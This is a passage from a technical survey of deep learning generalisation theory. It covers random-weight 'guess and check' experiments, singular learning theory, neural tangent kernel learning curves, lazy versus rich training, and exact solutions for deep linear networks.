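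A more direct test leaves out gradient descent. In 2023, Chiang and colleagues used a procedure they called guess and check, which draws random weights until the network classifies every training example correctly. They reported test accuracy similar to that of trained networks, and argued that solutions that generalise well take up much more of the space of weights than those that don't. The number of draws needed grows exponentially with the number of training examples, so such experiments use at most a few dozen examples.

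Peleg and Hein (2024) traced the result to the starting weights in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. They compared 2,000 small convolutional networks from each method, all fitted to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues used, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, trained networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and those found by guess and check averaged 82.8%. Weights this large produce large outputs, so once a network classifies the training images correctly, the loss and its gradient almost vanish and training practically stops. With a standard initialisation, the trained networks reached 96.3%.

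Guess and check did not improve, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of a ReLU network by a positive number doesn't change which class the network picks. Both initialisations therefore give the same prior over classifiers, so the prior cannot explain the difference of almost 13 percentage points between them. The architecture still contributes a great deal, since networks with random weights that fit just 16 images are right far more often than the 50% expected from guessing. When Peleg and Hein started training from networks that guess and check had found, accuracy rose in almost all cases.

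Wider networks generalised better when trained by gradient descent, but about the same when found by guess and check. Adding depth made generalisation worse under guess and check, and either made no difference or hurt under gradient descent. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of width to the optimiser and the effect of depth to the architecture, and they limit the claim about depth to small training sets.

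Theorists have since proved that guess and check works under certain conditions. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, assume that a narrow "teacher" network computes the correct labels. Take a two-layer network with $d_0$ inputs and $d_1$ hidden units, whose weights each take one of $Q$ values, including zero. If the teacher has $d_1^\star$ hidden units, the larger network copies it exactly when $d_1^\star$ of its units have the teacher's weights and every other unit has an output weight of zero. The incoming weights of those other units can be anything. The chance $p$ of a random copy is therefore at least

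$$Q^{-(d_0d_1^\star+d_1)}.$$

Guess and check needs at most about $1/p$ draws to find a copy of the teacher, so it effectively chooses from a list of $1/p$ functions fixed before the data arrived. By a standard result in learning theory, the number of examples needed for an error of $\epsilon$ then grows as $\ln(1/p)/\epsilon$. With 100 inputs, five teacher units, 1,000 hidden units and four possible values per weight, about 21,000 examples guarantee an error below 10% with 95% confidence. Counting all 101,000 weights instead would give a bound of 1.4 million examples.

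The argument depends mostly on the assumption about the teacher, and that assumption is hard to check on real data. A meaningful guarantee for ResNet50, a standard image network, on ImageNet would require that a teacher exists with about a twentieth as many channels in each layer. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that even if such a network exists, ordinary training might not find it.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the proof to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. If a network of width $w$ and depth $d$ computes the target closely enough, a random network of width $W$ and depth $D$ that fits the training data has an error of at most roughly $wdWD/n$, ignoring logarithms and some constants. They also allow for wrong labels in the training set, although the guarantee then weakens in proportion to $W$.

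In both proofs, wider networks need more examples. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the width grows but the amount of data doesn't. The task is to recover a matrix from a few weighted sums of its entries, given that the matrix has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few. The model is a product of weight matrices, sometimes with a function such as tanh in between. As the width grows, the entries of a random product become independent draws from a bell curve. Fitting the weighted sums then provides no information about the rest of the matrix, so guess and check does no better than ignoring the training data. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small random weights does recover the matrix in the two-layer linear case.

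Depth had the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so if the true matrix also has rank one, guess and check approaches perfect generalisation as layers are added. This result is for linear networks with normalised weights, and Peleg and Hein saw the reverse with images. Both findings could hold if depth changes the prior in a way that suits some targets and not others. Random weights that fit the data therefore do not always generalise. They do when the prior matches the target and the network is not too wide for the data, though even then gradient descent may do better.

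### Counting effective weights

The proofs about teachers rely on redundancy, meaning that many settings of the weights compute the same function. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures this redundancy around a particular solution. It treats the network as a Bayesian learner and measures the volume of weight space where the loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\epsilon$, that volume shrinks as $\epsilon^\lambda$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient.

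With $n$ examples, the learner can hardly distinguish weights whose average losses differ by less than $1/n$, so the surviving volume is about $n^{-\lambda}$. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the total probability that the learner gives to the data. If $L$ is the lowest average loss, it is approximately

$$F_n\approx nL+\lambda\log n.$$

The expected loss on the next example is the increase in $F_n$ from $n$ to $n+1$. Since $\log(n+1)-\log n\approx 1/n$, that increase is about $L+\lambda/n$, so the generalisation error above the minimum is about $\lambda/n$.

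Consider two weights $a$ and $b$, each between −1 and 1. If the excess loss is $a^2+b^2$, the weights with excess loss below $\epsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. This is the ordinary case, in which $\lambda$ is half the number of weights. Now suppose the model multiplies its weights, $f(x)=abx$, and the correct output is always zero. The excess loss is then proportional to $a^2b^2$, which is zero whenever either weight is zero. The low-loss region is a cross along the two axes with area $4\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\big(1+\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1\epsilon\big)$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. At $\epsilon=1/100$, the disc covers 0.8% of the square of possible weights and the cross covers 33%. At $\epsilon=1/10{,}000$, the disc covers 0.008% and the cross 5.6%. Because $\lambda=\tfrac12$, the second model generalises like an ordinary model with one weight, although it has two.

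The free energy also predicts abrupt changes. Suppose one region of weight space has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a $\lambda$ 5 lower. The learner favours the less accurate region until $0.01n$ exceeds $5\log n$, at about 4,200 examples, and then switches to the more accurate one. Some researchers use this picture to interpret the staged development of small transformers.

Critics who prefer to explain generalisation by the prior over functions object that nothing in these theorems connects a low $\lambda$ with a simple function. A model with two weights shows the problem. Let $f(x)=a\,h(x)+(1-a)\,b$, where $h$ is a fixed, non-constant function. To compute $h$, the model needs $a=1$, and $b$ can be anything, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. To compute a particular constant, it needs $a=0$ and the right value of $b$, so $\lambda=1$. Random weights therefore come close to $h$ far more often than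 to any one constant, even if $h$ is a table of random numbers. The formula $\lambda/n$ is still correct, but it implies good generalisation from little data only if this model has a low $\lambda$ for the true function. The critics add that the theorems concern the limit of unlimited data, where classical theory already explains generalisation, and assume a smoother loss than ReLU networks have.

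Defenders reply that $\lambda$ measures how much information it takes to specify a function within a given model, not simplicity in general. Kolmogorov complexity likewise depends on the choice of programming language, although only up to a constant. They regard models like the one above as contrived and argue that in actual networks, simple functions do leave more weights free. For example, if a target needs only three hidden units, a network with four can represent it with one switched off and that unit's incoming weights set to anything, whereas a target that needs all four leaves no such freedom.

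The critics mostly accept this about neural networks. They argue that the link between low $\lambda$ and simplicity then comes from how networks turn weights into functions, which has to be studied separately. The simplicity bound has a similar problem. It implies that any simple rule for turning weights into functions must give most complex functions a low probability. This also applies to fitting high-degree polynomials, which often generalises badly. Neither theory has yet shown why neural networks in particular give a high probability to so many useful functions.

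### The path and the features

Both theories describe the end state of learning but not how training reaches it. A Bayesian posterior changes with the number of examples, while training uses the same examples repeatedly. If the free energy predicts a switch at 4,200 examples, it doesn't follow that a network training on 10,000 examples will switch at some step during training. Showing that would require a further argument about how gradient descent moves through weight space. The effect of the starting weights in Peleg and Hein's experiment suggests that this argument would have to include the size of those weights.

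The features are missing too. The hidden units $\max(u-v,0)$ and $\max(v-u,0)$ add up to the distance between $u$ and $v$. For positive inputs, another network can compute the same distance as

$$2\max(u-v,0)-\max(u,0)+\max(v,0),$$

which uses three hidden units, two of which just copy an input. The prior over functions adds the probabilities of both networks together, because they compute the same function. The learning coefficient may differ between them, but it is a single number and doesn't identify what any hidden unit computes. Mingard, Rees and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are unlikely to explain how feature learning improves generalisation, and the Gaussian process that stands in for the network in much of this work has no feature learning at all.

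## What does the theory of networks with fixed features explain?

The prior over functions describes a network before training. In *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler studied how very wide networks behave during training. Their work led to a theory that predicts how fast such a network learns and how large its test error will be. The theory assumes that the network's features stay at their random starting values, and many of its failures follow from that assumption.

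### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose gradient flow trains a network $f(x;\theta)$ on the squared loss. Each weight moves against its gradient, and each movement changes the output on every input. Adding up these changes gives the speed at which the output on any input $x$ changes:

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

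The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. To compute $K(x,x')$, one multiplies the sensitivities of the outputs on $x$ and $x'$ to each weight, then sums these products over all the weights. If $K(x,x')$ is large, correcting an error on $x'$ also shifts the output on $x$ a lot. In the two-weight model $f=w_1u+w_2v$, the sensitivities are the inputs $u$ and $v$, so $K$ for the example $(1,2)$ with itself is $1^2+2^2=5$, which is the 5 in the solution $(1-e^{-5t})(1,2)$.

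The equation is exact for a network of any size, but it is hard to solve because $K$ usually changes with the weights. Jacot and colleagues proved that this difficulty disappears in the limit of infinite width. As *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) summarises the theorem, the kernel of a fully connected network converges to a fixed kernel that stays the same throughout any training run of limited length.

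In a two-layer network with $m$ hidden units, whose output is the sum over the units divided by $\sqrt m$, the gradient for each weight is of order $1/\sqrt m$, and so is the distance the weight moves. The $m$ small changes still add up to a change of order one in the output, because $m\times\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\times\frac{1}{\sqrt m}=1$. In this regime, called the lazy regime, a network with a million hidden units can therefore fit its data while each unit changes by only about a thousandth.

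With $K$ fixed, the equation becomes linear and has a simple solution. The matrix with entries $K(x_i,x_j)/n$ has $n$ eigenvectors, which are patterns of error across the training set that the matrix only rescales. If it rescales pattern $k$ by the eigenvalue $\mu_k$, the part of the training error that follows this pattern shrinks as

$$r_k(t)=r_k(0)\,e^{-\mu_k t}.$$

Each pattern, or eigenmode, decays at its own rate and does not affect the others. For example, if there are two training inputs and the matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, its eigenvalues are 1.8, for errors that are equal on both inputs, and 0.2, for errors that are opposite. The network removes the shared error nine times as fast as it learns to tell the two inputs apart.

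If the network's output starts at zero and training runs to the end, the result is kernel regression, an older method that predicts the output for a new input as a weighted sum of the kernel's values between that input and each training input. Kernel ridge regression adds a penalty of strength $\delta$, the ridge, which stops it from fitting the training data exactly.

### How the examples divide among the modes

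Test error depends on the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are the counterpart of the kernel matrix's eigenvectors for the whole data distribution. A function $\phi$ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ if averaging $K(x,x')\phi(x')$ over all inputs $x'$ from that distribution gives $\lambda\phi(x)$. Any target that the kernel can learn is a sum of eigenfunctions. For common networks, the eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues tend to be smooth.

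Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, measure how well the method learns a target $f$ by its learnability, which is the product of $f$ and the learned function, averaged over inputs and random training sets, with $f$ scaled so that its average square is 1. An eigenfunction's learnability ranges from 0, when the method has learned none of it, to 1, when the method has learned it completely. Their central theorem is that without a ridge penalty, the learnabilities of any complete set of uncorrelated target functions add up to exactly $n$, the number of training examples. With a penalty, they add up to less.

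The two-weight model illustrates the theorem. Let $u$ and $v$ be uncorrelated, each with an average square of 1, and let the only training input be (1, 2). If the target is $u$, the label is 1, and training from zero gives the weights (0.2, 0.4), so the learnability of $u$ is 0.2. If the target is $v$, the label is 2, the weights are (0.4, 0.8), and the learnability of $v$ is 0.8. The two learnabilities add up to 1, the number of training examples. A different input can change the two values but not their sum.

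The theorem is similar to the no-free-lunch results but easier to apply. Those results average over every possible target, whereas the theorem needs only a basis, so it limits what a given kernel can learn from a given number of examples. Raising one eigenvalue can only improve learning of its own eigenfunction and can only worsen learning of the others.

How the total divides depends on a threshold $\kappa$, the positive solution of

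$$n=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}+\frac{\delta}{\kappa}.$$

Mode $i$ then has learnability $L_i=\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\kappa)$, which is near 1 if the eigenvalue is far above $\kappa$ and near 0 if it is far below. As the number of examples grows, $\kappa$ falls and more modes rise above it. For a target that contains mode $i$ with coefficient $v_i$, and labels with noise of variance $\epsilon^2$, the expected test error is

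$$\mathcal E=\frac{n}{n-\sum_i L_i^2}\left(\sum_i(1-L_i)^2v_i^2+\epsilon^2\right).$$

The fraction in front is always greater than 1. It is the factor by which the method overfits pure noise.

Consider a kernel with one strong mode of eigenvalue 1 and ten weak modes of eigenvalue 0.1, trained on four examples with no noise and no ridge. The threshold satisfies $\frac{1}{1+\kappa}+\frac{1}{0.1+\kappa}=4$, so $\kappa\approx0.215$. The strong mode has learnability 0.82 and each weak mode 0.32, and apart from rounding, $0.82+10\times0.32$ equals 4, the number of examples. The factor in front is 1.73. The test error is therefore about $1.73\times0.18^2\approx0.05$ for a unit target on the strong mode and $1.73\times0.68^2\approx0.81$ for one on a weak mode, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

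| Examples | Threshold κ | Learnability, strong mode | Learnability, each weak mode | Test error, strong target | Test error, weak target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.547 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.215 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.042 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

With a single example, the error on a weak target is 1.09, which is worse than with no data, because the method wrongly attributes most of the label to the strong mode. Simon, Dickens and colleagues derive a general condition under which this happens, and the weak modes here satisfy it. They use the condition to explain kernel experiments in which test error rose from the first example onwards.

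The sum rule is a theorem, but the formula for test error is not, because its derivation assumes that one can replace the kernel's features with independent draws from a bell curve that have the same statistics. Simon, Dickens and colleagues therefore tested the formula on fully connected ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 500 units each. The targets were eigenfunctions on three artificial domains and two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The predicted learnabilities and test errors agreed well with those of the trained networks, and in one experiment the agreement held even for layers of 20 units. For the images, they had to estimate the eigenvalues numerically from a large sample of the data.

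The formula also explains why, as Nakkiran and colleagues found in 2020, a network stopped after a given number of steps does about as well whether its training set is large or small, unless the set is so small that the network has already fitted it. Stopping early has nearly the same effect as a ridge penalty of strength $n$ divided by the training time. At first $\kappa$ depends only on the training time, and later only on the number of examples, so extra examples make no difference early in training. Simon, Dickens and colleagues used kernel regression on two-class MNIST to reproduce the shape of the curves for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The match is qualitative, because both the learner and the data differ.

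### Learning curves from raw image statistics

A theory that needs the kernel's eigenfunctions is not much use if finding them always requires a large computation on the data. In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) replaced that computation with a formula for rotation-invariant kernels, whose value depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. These include the tangent kernels of infinitely wide fully connected networks.

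The formula starts from the principal components of the data, the uncorrelated directions along which the images vary, and the variance $\gamma_i$ along each. Karkada and colleagues propose that the eigenfunctions are approximately products of Hermite polynomials in these components. The Hermite polynomials are $x$, $(x^2-1)/\sqrt2$ and so on, adjusted so that they are uncorrelated for bell-curve data. The product with degree $\alpha_i$ in component $i$ has the eigenvalue

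$$\lambda\approx c_\ell\,\gamma_1^{\alpha_1}\gamma_2^{\alpha_2}\cdots,$$

where $\ell$ is the total degree and $c_\ell$ depends on the kernel and the typical size of the inputs. Take the kernel $e^{x\cdot x'}$, for which every $c_\ell$ is 1, and two components with variances 0.1 and 0.01. A linear function of the first component has eigenvalue 0.1. A linear function of the second has 0.01, the same as the quadratic function of the first. The product of the two components has 0.001, so kernel regression learns it last.

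They proved the formula for bell-curve data in two limiting cases, then tested it on images from CIFAR-5m (a much larger set of CIFAR-like images), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. They predicted each learning curve, which plots test error against the number of training examples, using only the variances and covariances of the pixels and the target's coefficients in the Hermite basis, which they estimated from the labels. The predictions matched the learning curves of kernel regression for several kernels and targets, including two-class versions of the true labels. For polynomial targets, they also predicted the number of examples needed to halve the error.

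Karkada and colleagues show that the formula usually fails if any one of three conditions is broken. The coefficients $c_\ell$ must fall fast enough with the degree. For kernels that are not smooth, such as the tangent kernel of a ReLU network, the data must vary in many directions. The data must also be close enough to Gaussian, a condition that, surprisingly, complicated images meet better than simple ones. The formula's fit worsened from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST to simple tabular data.

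Karkada and colleagues call this a proof of concept for end-to-end theories on real datasets. The description fits the learner they study, since they calculate its test error from measurements of the data without a training run, and they state the limits of the calculation. But that learner is a poor model of a good image network. A rotation-invariant kernel gives the same results if someone scrambles the pixels of every image in the same way, so it can't benefit from convolution as the Inception network does.

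Some of the theory carries over to networks whose features change. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks in the rich regime, each on one Hermite polynomial, and measured how long the error took to fall to 0.1. The eigenvalues $\lambda$ predicted the order in which the networks learned the polynomials, but the time grew as $1/\sqrt\lambda$, whereas in a lazy network it would grow as $1/\lambda$. A mode with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller would therefore take about ten times as long to learn, rather than 100 times as long.

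### Where fixed features fall short

The sum rule shows which targets are hard for a fixed kernel. One example is the parity function of $d$ bits, with $d$ odd, which depends only on whether the number of ones is even or odd. Each subset of the bits has its own parity function, and these are the eigenfunctions of every rotation-invariant kernel on bit strings. There are $2^{d-1}$ subsets of odd size, and the parity of all $d$ bits is no more learnable than the parity of any other odd-sized subset. Since the learnabilities add up to at most $n$, the learnability of the full parity is at most $n/2^{d-1}$, and its test error is at least $(1-n/2^{d-1})^2$. For 31 bits, an error of 0.25 requires at least about 537 million examples.

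Many useful targets have a simpler structure that a fixed kernel can't exploit. A multi-index function, for example, has many inputs but depends on only a few directions among them. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, tested polynomials of degree 5 that depend on three hidden directions among 20 inputs. Someone who knew the three directions would have only 56 coefficients to estimate. The kernel treats all directions alike when the inputs vary equally in all of them. Under the formula of Karkada and colleagues, all 42,504 fifth-degree Hermite polynomials in 20 inputs have the same eigenvalue, so with 1,000 examples each has a learnability of at most 2.4%.

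Göring, London and colleagues compared trained networks with the networks' tangent kernels. On the multi-index functions, the networks were better by orders of magnitude once they had more than about 1,000 examples. The result was similar for a staircase function of 30 inputs, each 1 or −1. A staircase function is a sum of products that can be ordered so that each brings in at least one new input, as in $z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3$. When the weights were scaled so that features could change at any width, the threshold didn't depend on the width once the network was wide enough. The paper also lists a range of targets for which theorists have proved that kernels need far more examples than two-layer networks.

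On CIFAR-10, however, a convolutional network and its tangent kernel improved at a similar rate up to about 10,000 training examples. Göring, London and colleagues attribute this to how much of the target lies in the kernel's modes with large eigenvalues. The kernel of a convolutional network gives large eigenvalues to smooth functions that depend on nearby pixels, which suits photographs, whereas the staircase function lies mostly in modes with small eigenvalues. So architecture can help a great deal even when no features change.

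### Lazy and rich training

Networks with the same architecture can train with nearly fixed features or learn new ones. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) that almost any model can train in the lazy regime if its output starts close to zero and is multiplied by a large enough number. The weights then hardly move, so the model behaves like its linear approximation around the starting point.

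A model with two weights shows the effect. Let $f(x)=\alpha(ab-1)x$, where $bx$ is the hidden feature. The weights start at $a=b=1$, so the output starts at zero. The only training example is $x=1$ with correct answer 1, and fitting it requires $ab=1+1/\alpha$. Gradient flow keeps the weights equal and fits the example exactly whether $\alpha$ is 100 or 0.1. With $\alpha=100$, the weights end at about 1.005 and the tangent kernel grows by 1%, so the feature barely changes. With $\alpha=0.1$, they end at about 3.3 and the kernel grows elevenfold, which is rich training.

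Chizat and colleagues demonstrate the same thing with a two-layer ReLU network, which becomes lazy when its random starting weights are large. If the network has no constants $b_j$, doubling every weight quadruples its output, so large weights act like a large $\alpha$. Width alone doesn't make a network lazy. If the sum over $m$ hidden units is divided by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$, each unit must change by an amount of order one for the output to change that much, so the features move however wide the network is. Whether a network is lazy therefore depends on a scaling that the experimenter chooses. Theorists have proposed a late move from lazy to rich training as a cause of grokking.

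### Strong features and good features

Zhao warns that a theorem about the lazy regime may explain why wide networks fit their data without explaining feature learning. Göring, London and colleagues argue that measures of how much the features change capture the strength of feature learning but not the quality of the features. They define quality by the feature learning gap, which is the test error of the network's tangent kernel minus the test error of the network when both are trained on the same number of examples.

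Their test compares networks trained on true labels with networks trained on shuffled ones. A network can't learn features that generalise from shuffled labels, so a measure of quality should distinguish the two. They tried three kinds of measure:

- The change in the tangent kernel during training. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it was about the same for true and shuffled labels. For a fully connected network on the staircase function, it did grow more with true labels from around 3,000 examples. But when they multiplied the network's output by 100, the difference vanished, while the test error stayed much the same.
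- The number of features in the last hidden layer that are needed to account for 95% of the network's output. A small number is a sign of strong feature learning. It didn't distinguish true labels from shuffled ones on either task.
- The share of a hidden dimension that each feature occupies. With 20,000 examples of the staircase function, the first layer showed a sensible pattern for true labels, with a few features in use and the rest near zero. In the last layer, it was the network trained on shuffled labels that showed this pattern, although its test loss was 6.4 and that of the other network was 0.0000002.

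These results show that large changes in the features are not enough for good generalisation. They are not necessary either, because a network can generalise well with almost no change if its starting kernel already suits the task. The feature learning gap is the difference between two test errors, so it measures how much the features helped but doesn't explain what made them good. In an appendix, Göring, London and colleagues report a variant of the last-layer measure that does follow the test error closely. It counts how many features are needed to account for the target function instead of the network's own output, so it requires knowing the target in advance.

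### A model in which the features move

In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) tried to predict generalisation in networks whose features change. The colleagues include Mingard and Louis, who also belong to the group that argues for the prior over functions. They studied two-layer networks trained by gradient descent with weight decay and added random noise. If such training runs long enough in tiny steps, the distribution of the weights converges to the posterior of a Bayesian learner.

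That distribution is too complicated to calculate, because the best weights for each hidden unit depend on all the other units. A mean-field model replaces the influence of the other units with their average. One guesses the average, works out how a single unit would behave, computes the resulting average, and repeats until the guessed and computed averages agree. If the network is infinitely wide and its output is divided by the square root of its width, the model reduces to kernel ridge regression and the features stay fixed.

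At finite width, the model predicts a sudden change as the number of examples grows. Göring, Nam and colleagues tested this on a sparse parity, the product of four out of 35 inputs, each 1 or −1. Below a critical number of examples, the model's units stay at their random starting distribution and the output contains no part of the target. Above it, that state becomes unstable and the units align with the target. Networks with 512 hidden units also changed abruptly, at roughly the predicted point, while the kernel theory predicted only a smooth rise. But after the change, the networks' test error fell much faster than the model's.

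They traced the difference to a feedback between units. All the units receive the same error signal, but those that happen to be slightly better aligned with the target get larger updates. As these units improve the output, the error shrinks, and weight decay outweighs the error signal in the other units. In the trained network, only nine of the 512 units were strongly related to the target, and their weights for the four relevant inputs were much larger than for the other 31. A model in which every unit follows the same average can't reproduce this.

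Göring, Nam and colleagues therefore gave each input its own adjustable penalty on the weights, shared by all the units. If the weights for an input grow, its penalty falls, which lets them grow further. With this one addition, the model closely matched the networks' test error across different numbers of examples and levels of noise. They also proved that the noise level at which learning breaks down no longer depends on the number of irrelevant inputs. The proof assumes unlimited data and a small initial advantage for the relevant inputs.

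By the six tests, this account goes further than the kernel theory in one respect, because it predicts that features form and how much data they need. But the researchers chose the adjustable penalties after seeing what trained networks do, so the feature selection is partly built into the model from observation. They acknowledge that the model covers only two layers, may work best when a few inputs matter, and describes the end of training but not how training gets there. The repeated guesses used to calculate its solution don't correspond to training steps.

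## Can every step be solved in a deep linear network?

In a deep linear network, theorists can calculate the whole course of training, including how the features change. Such a network is an ordinary one without the function $\sigma$. With two layers it computes

$$f(x)=W_2W_1x,$$

where the matrix $W_1$ holds the weights from the inputs to the hidden units and $W_2$ those from the hidden units to the outputs. The hidden layer adds nothing to what the network can represent, but it changes how the network learns, because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights of the other. *Neural networks* (2023) describes an exact solution for training and test error over time as a "gold standard" of understanding, and reports that linear networks have one.

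### One equation for each mode

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived the solution for the squared loss under three assumptions. The first is that the inputs are whitened, meaning that they all have the same variance and are uncorrelated. The training data then affect gradient flow only through the input-output correlation matrix, which lists the average product of each output with each input.

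A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits any matrix into modes. Each mode has a pattern across the inputs, a pattern across the outputs and a strength $s$, its singular value. Suppose the correct outputs are

$$y_1=2.5x_1+1.5x_2,\qquad y_2=1.5x_1+2.5x_2.$$

Then $y_1+y_2=4(x_1+x_2)$ and $y_1-y_2=x_1-x_2$. The task has one mode of strength 4, which links the sum of the inputs to the sum of the outputs, and one of strength 1, which links the differences.

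The second assumption is an aligned start. The initial weights are small and already point along these patterns, and each mode has its own direction among the hidden units. From most other starts the modes compete with one another, which makes the equations hard to solve. From an aligned start they never interact, and two numbers describe each mode: $b$, the strength of its connection into the hidden layer, and $c$, the strength of its connection out. The network passes the mode on with strength $a=bc$, and its contribution to the loss is $\tfrac12(s-bc)^2$. Gradient flow gives

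$$\tau\frac{db}{dt}=c\,(s-bc),\qquad \tau\frac{dc}{dt}=b\,(s-bc),$$

where $\tau$, the inverse of the learning rate, sets the unit of time. The third assumption is that $b$ and $c$ start equal, which is roughly true of small random weights. They then stay equal, and the product rule of calculus gives

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=(b^2+c^2)(s-a)=2a(s-a).$$

From a starting strength $a_0$, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

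$$a(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/a_0}.$$

The mode reaches half its final strength at the time

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right).$$

With $\tau=1$ and $a_0=0.001$, this is about 1.04 for the mode of strength 4 and about 3.45 for the mode of strength 1. When the strong mode is halfway, the weak one has reached only 0.008. At $t=2$ the network computes roughly $2x_1+2x_2$ for both outputs, so it has learned what the two outputs have in common but hardly anything about how they differ. The loss drops in two steps with a plateau between them.

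The order comes from the factor $a$ in the equation, which makes a mode grow in proportion to its own current strength. A network with a single layer of weights lacks this factor. Its equation is $\tau\,da/dt=s-a$, and from a start at zero every mode reaches half strength at $t=0.69$. For $L$ layers of weights, Saxe and colleagues derive

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=L\,a^{2-2/L}(s-a),$$

which includes both cases.

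Saxe and colleagues compared the two-layer solution with simulations on 32 items, each described by 1,000 properties that they generated from a five-level family tree. Networks that started from small random weights, without alignment, followed the predicted curves reasonably well, with some delay. So did a network with tanh units, but they warn that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

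### From the order of learning to test error

So far the calculation covers only the training data. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, extended it to new inputs. They assume that a "teacher" matrix with only a few modes produces the correct outputs, and that the training outputs also contain random noise. The input-output correlation matrix is then the teacher plus a noise matrix. With whitened inputs and enough hidden units, only one product $W_2W_1$ minimises the training loss, and it reproduces both the teacher and the noise, so generalisation depends on when training stops.

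The noise has modes of its own. Let $A$ be the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs, with at least as many inputs as outputs, and measure strengths in units of the noise. In the limit of many inputs and outputs, the strengths of the noise modes lie between $1-\sqrt A$ and $1+\sqrt A$. A teacher mode of strength $\bar s$ stands out from them only if $\bar s>A^{1/4}$. It then appears in the training data with a larger strength,

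$$\hat s=\frac{\sqrt{(1+\bar s^2)(A+\bar s^2)}}{\bar s},$$

and with slightly distorted patterns. The overlap $O$ between the distorted patterns and the true ones satisfies

$$O^2=\left(1-\frac{A(1+\bar s^2)}{\bar s^2(A+\bar s^2)}\right)\left(1-\frac{A+\bar s^2}{\bar s^2(1+\bar s^2)}\right).$$

If the teacher has a single mode, the lowest test error gradient descent reaches is about $1-O^2$, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

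An example task has 100 inputs, 50 outputs, 100 training examples and one teacher mode of strength 3. In the data, the teacher mode has strength 3.25 and the noise modes have strengths between 0.29 and 1.71. Starting again from 0.001, the teacher mode reaches half strength at $t\approx1.24$ and the strongest noise mode at $t\approx2.18$. The best time to stop is $t\approx1.5$, when the strongest noise mode has reached 0.16 and the test error is about 0.16. A network trained to the end also learns all the noise, and its test error is about 5.6.

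The formulas also predict what happens when the task or the network changes:

- A teacher mode weaker than $A^{1/4}$, which is 0.84 here, is lost in the noise, and the network can't learn it from this task alone.
- Extra hidden units hardly change the lowest test error.
- If random outputs with the same overall variance replace the real ones, the teacher's contribution spreads over all 50 modes. The strongest mode then has a strength of about 1.85 instead of 3.25, and reaches half strength at 2.03 instead of 1.24. This gives a possible reason why Zhang and colleagues' networks took somewhat longer to fit random labels.

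In simulations, the theory very closely matched networks with aligned starting weights. Networks with random starting weights learned slightly later but reached almost exactly the predicted minimum test error. With three hidden layers the delay was longer, but the minimum errors still matched.

Learning strong modes first helps in this model because Lampinen and Ganguli assume that the teacher has a few strong modes and that the noise is spread thinly over many modes. Simon and colleagues describe it as a hypothesis that deep learning in general benefits in the same way. If the true rule consisted of many modes weaker than the noise, stopping early would discard that rule.

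Even when the assumption holds, gradient descent isn't the best method. When the teacher has several modes of different strengths, no single stopping time suits them all, because the strong modes overshoot while the weak ones are still growing. Lampinen and Ganguli give a direct procedure that does at least as well. It computes the modes of the training data, discards those within the noise range and shrinks each of the others to its ideal strength.

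Lampinen and Ganguli also trained networks with leaky ReLU units (a ReLU that lets through a small fraction of each negative input) on the same tasks. These networks also learned in stages and later overfitted, but they began overfitting earlier than the linear networks did. Lampinen and Ganguli suggest that noise modes can attach to strong modes that a nonlinear network has already learned.

### Lazy and rich starting points

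The third assumption, that $b$ and $c$ start equal, can be dropped. Whatever their starting values, gradient flow keeps $c^2-b^2$ constant. If $\lambda$ denotes this constant, then $(b^2+c^2)^2=\lambda^2+4a^2$, and the equation for a mode becomes

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=\sqrt{\lambda^2+4a^2}\,(s-a).$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is the earlier equation, which describes the rich regime. When $\lambda$ is much larger than the modes' strengths, the square root is almost constant, and every mode approaches its target as $1-e^{-|\lambda|t/\tau}$. This is the lazy regime. With $\lambda=20$, $\tau=1$ and a product that starts near zero, the modes of strength 4 and 1 both reach half strength at $t\approx0.035$, and their times differ by less than 1%.

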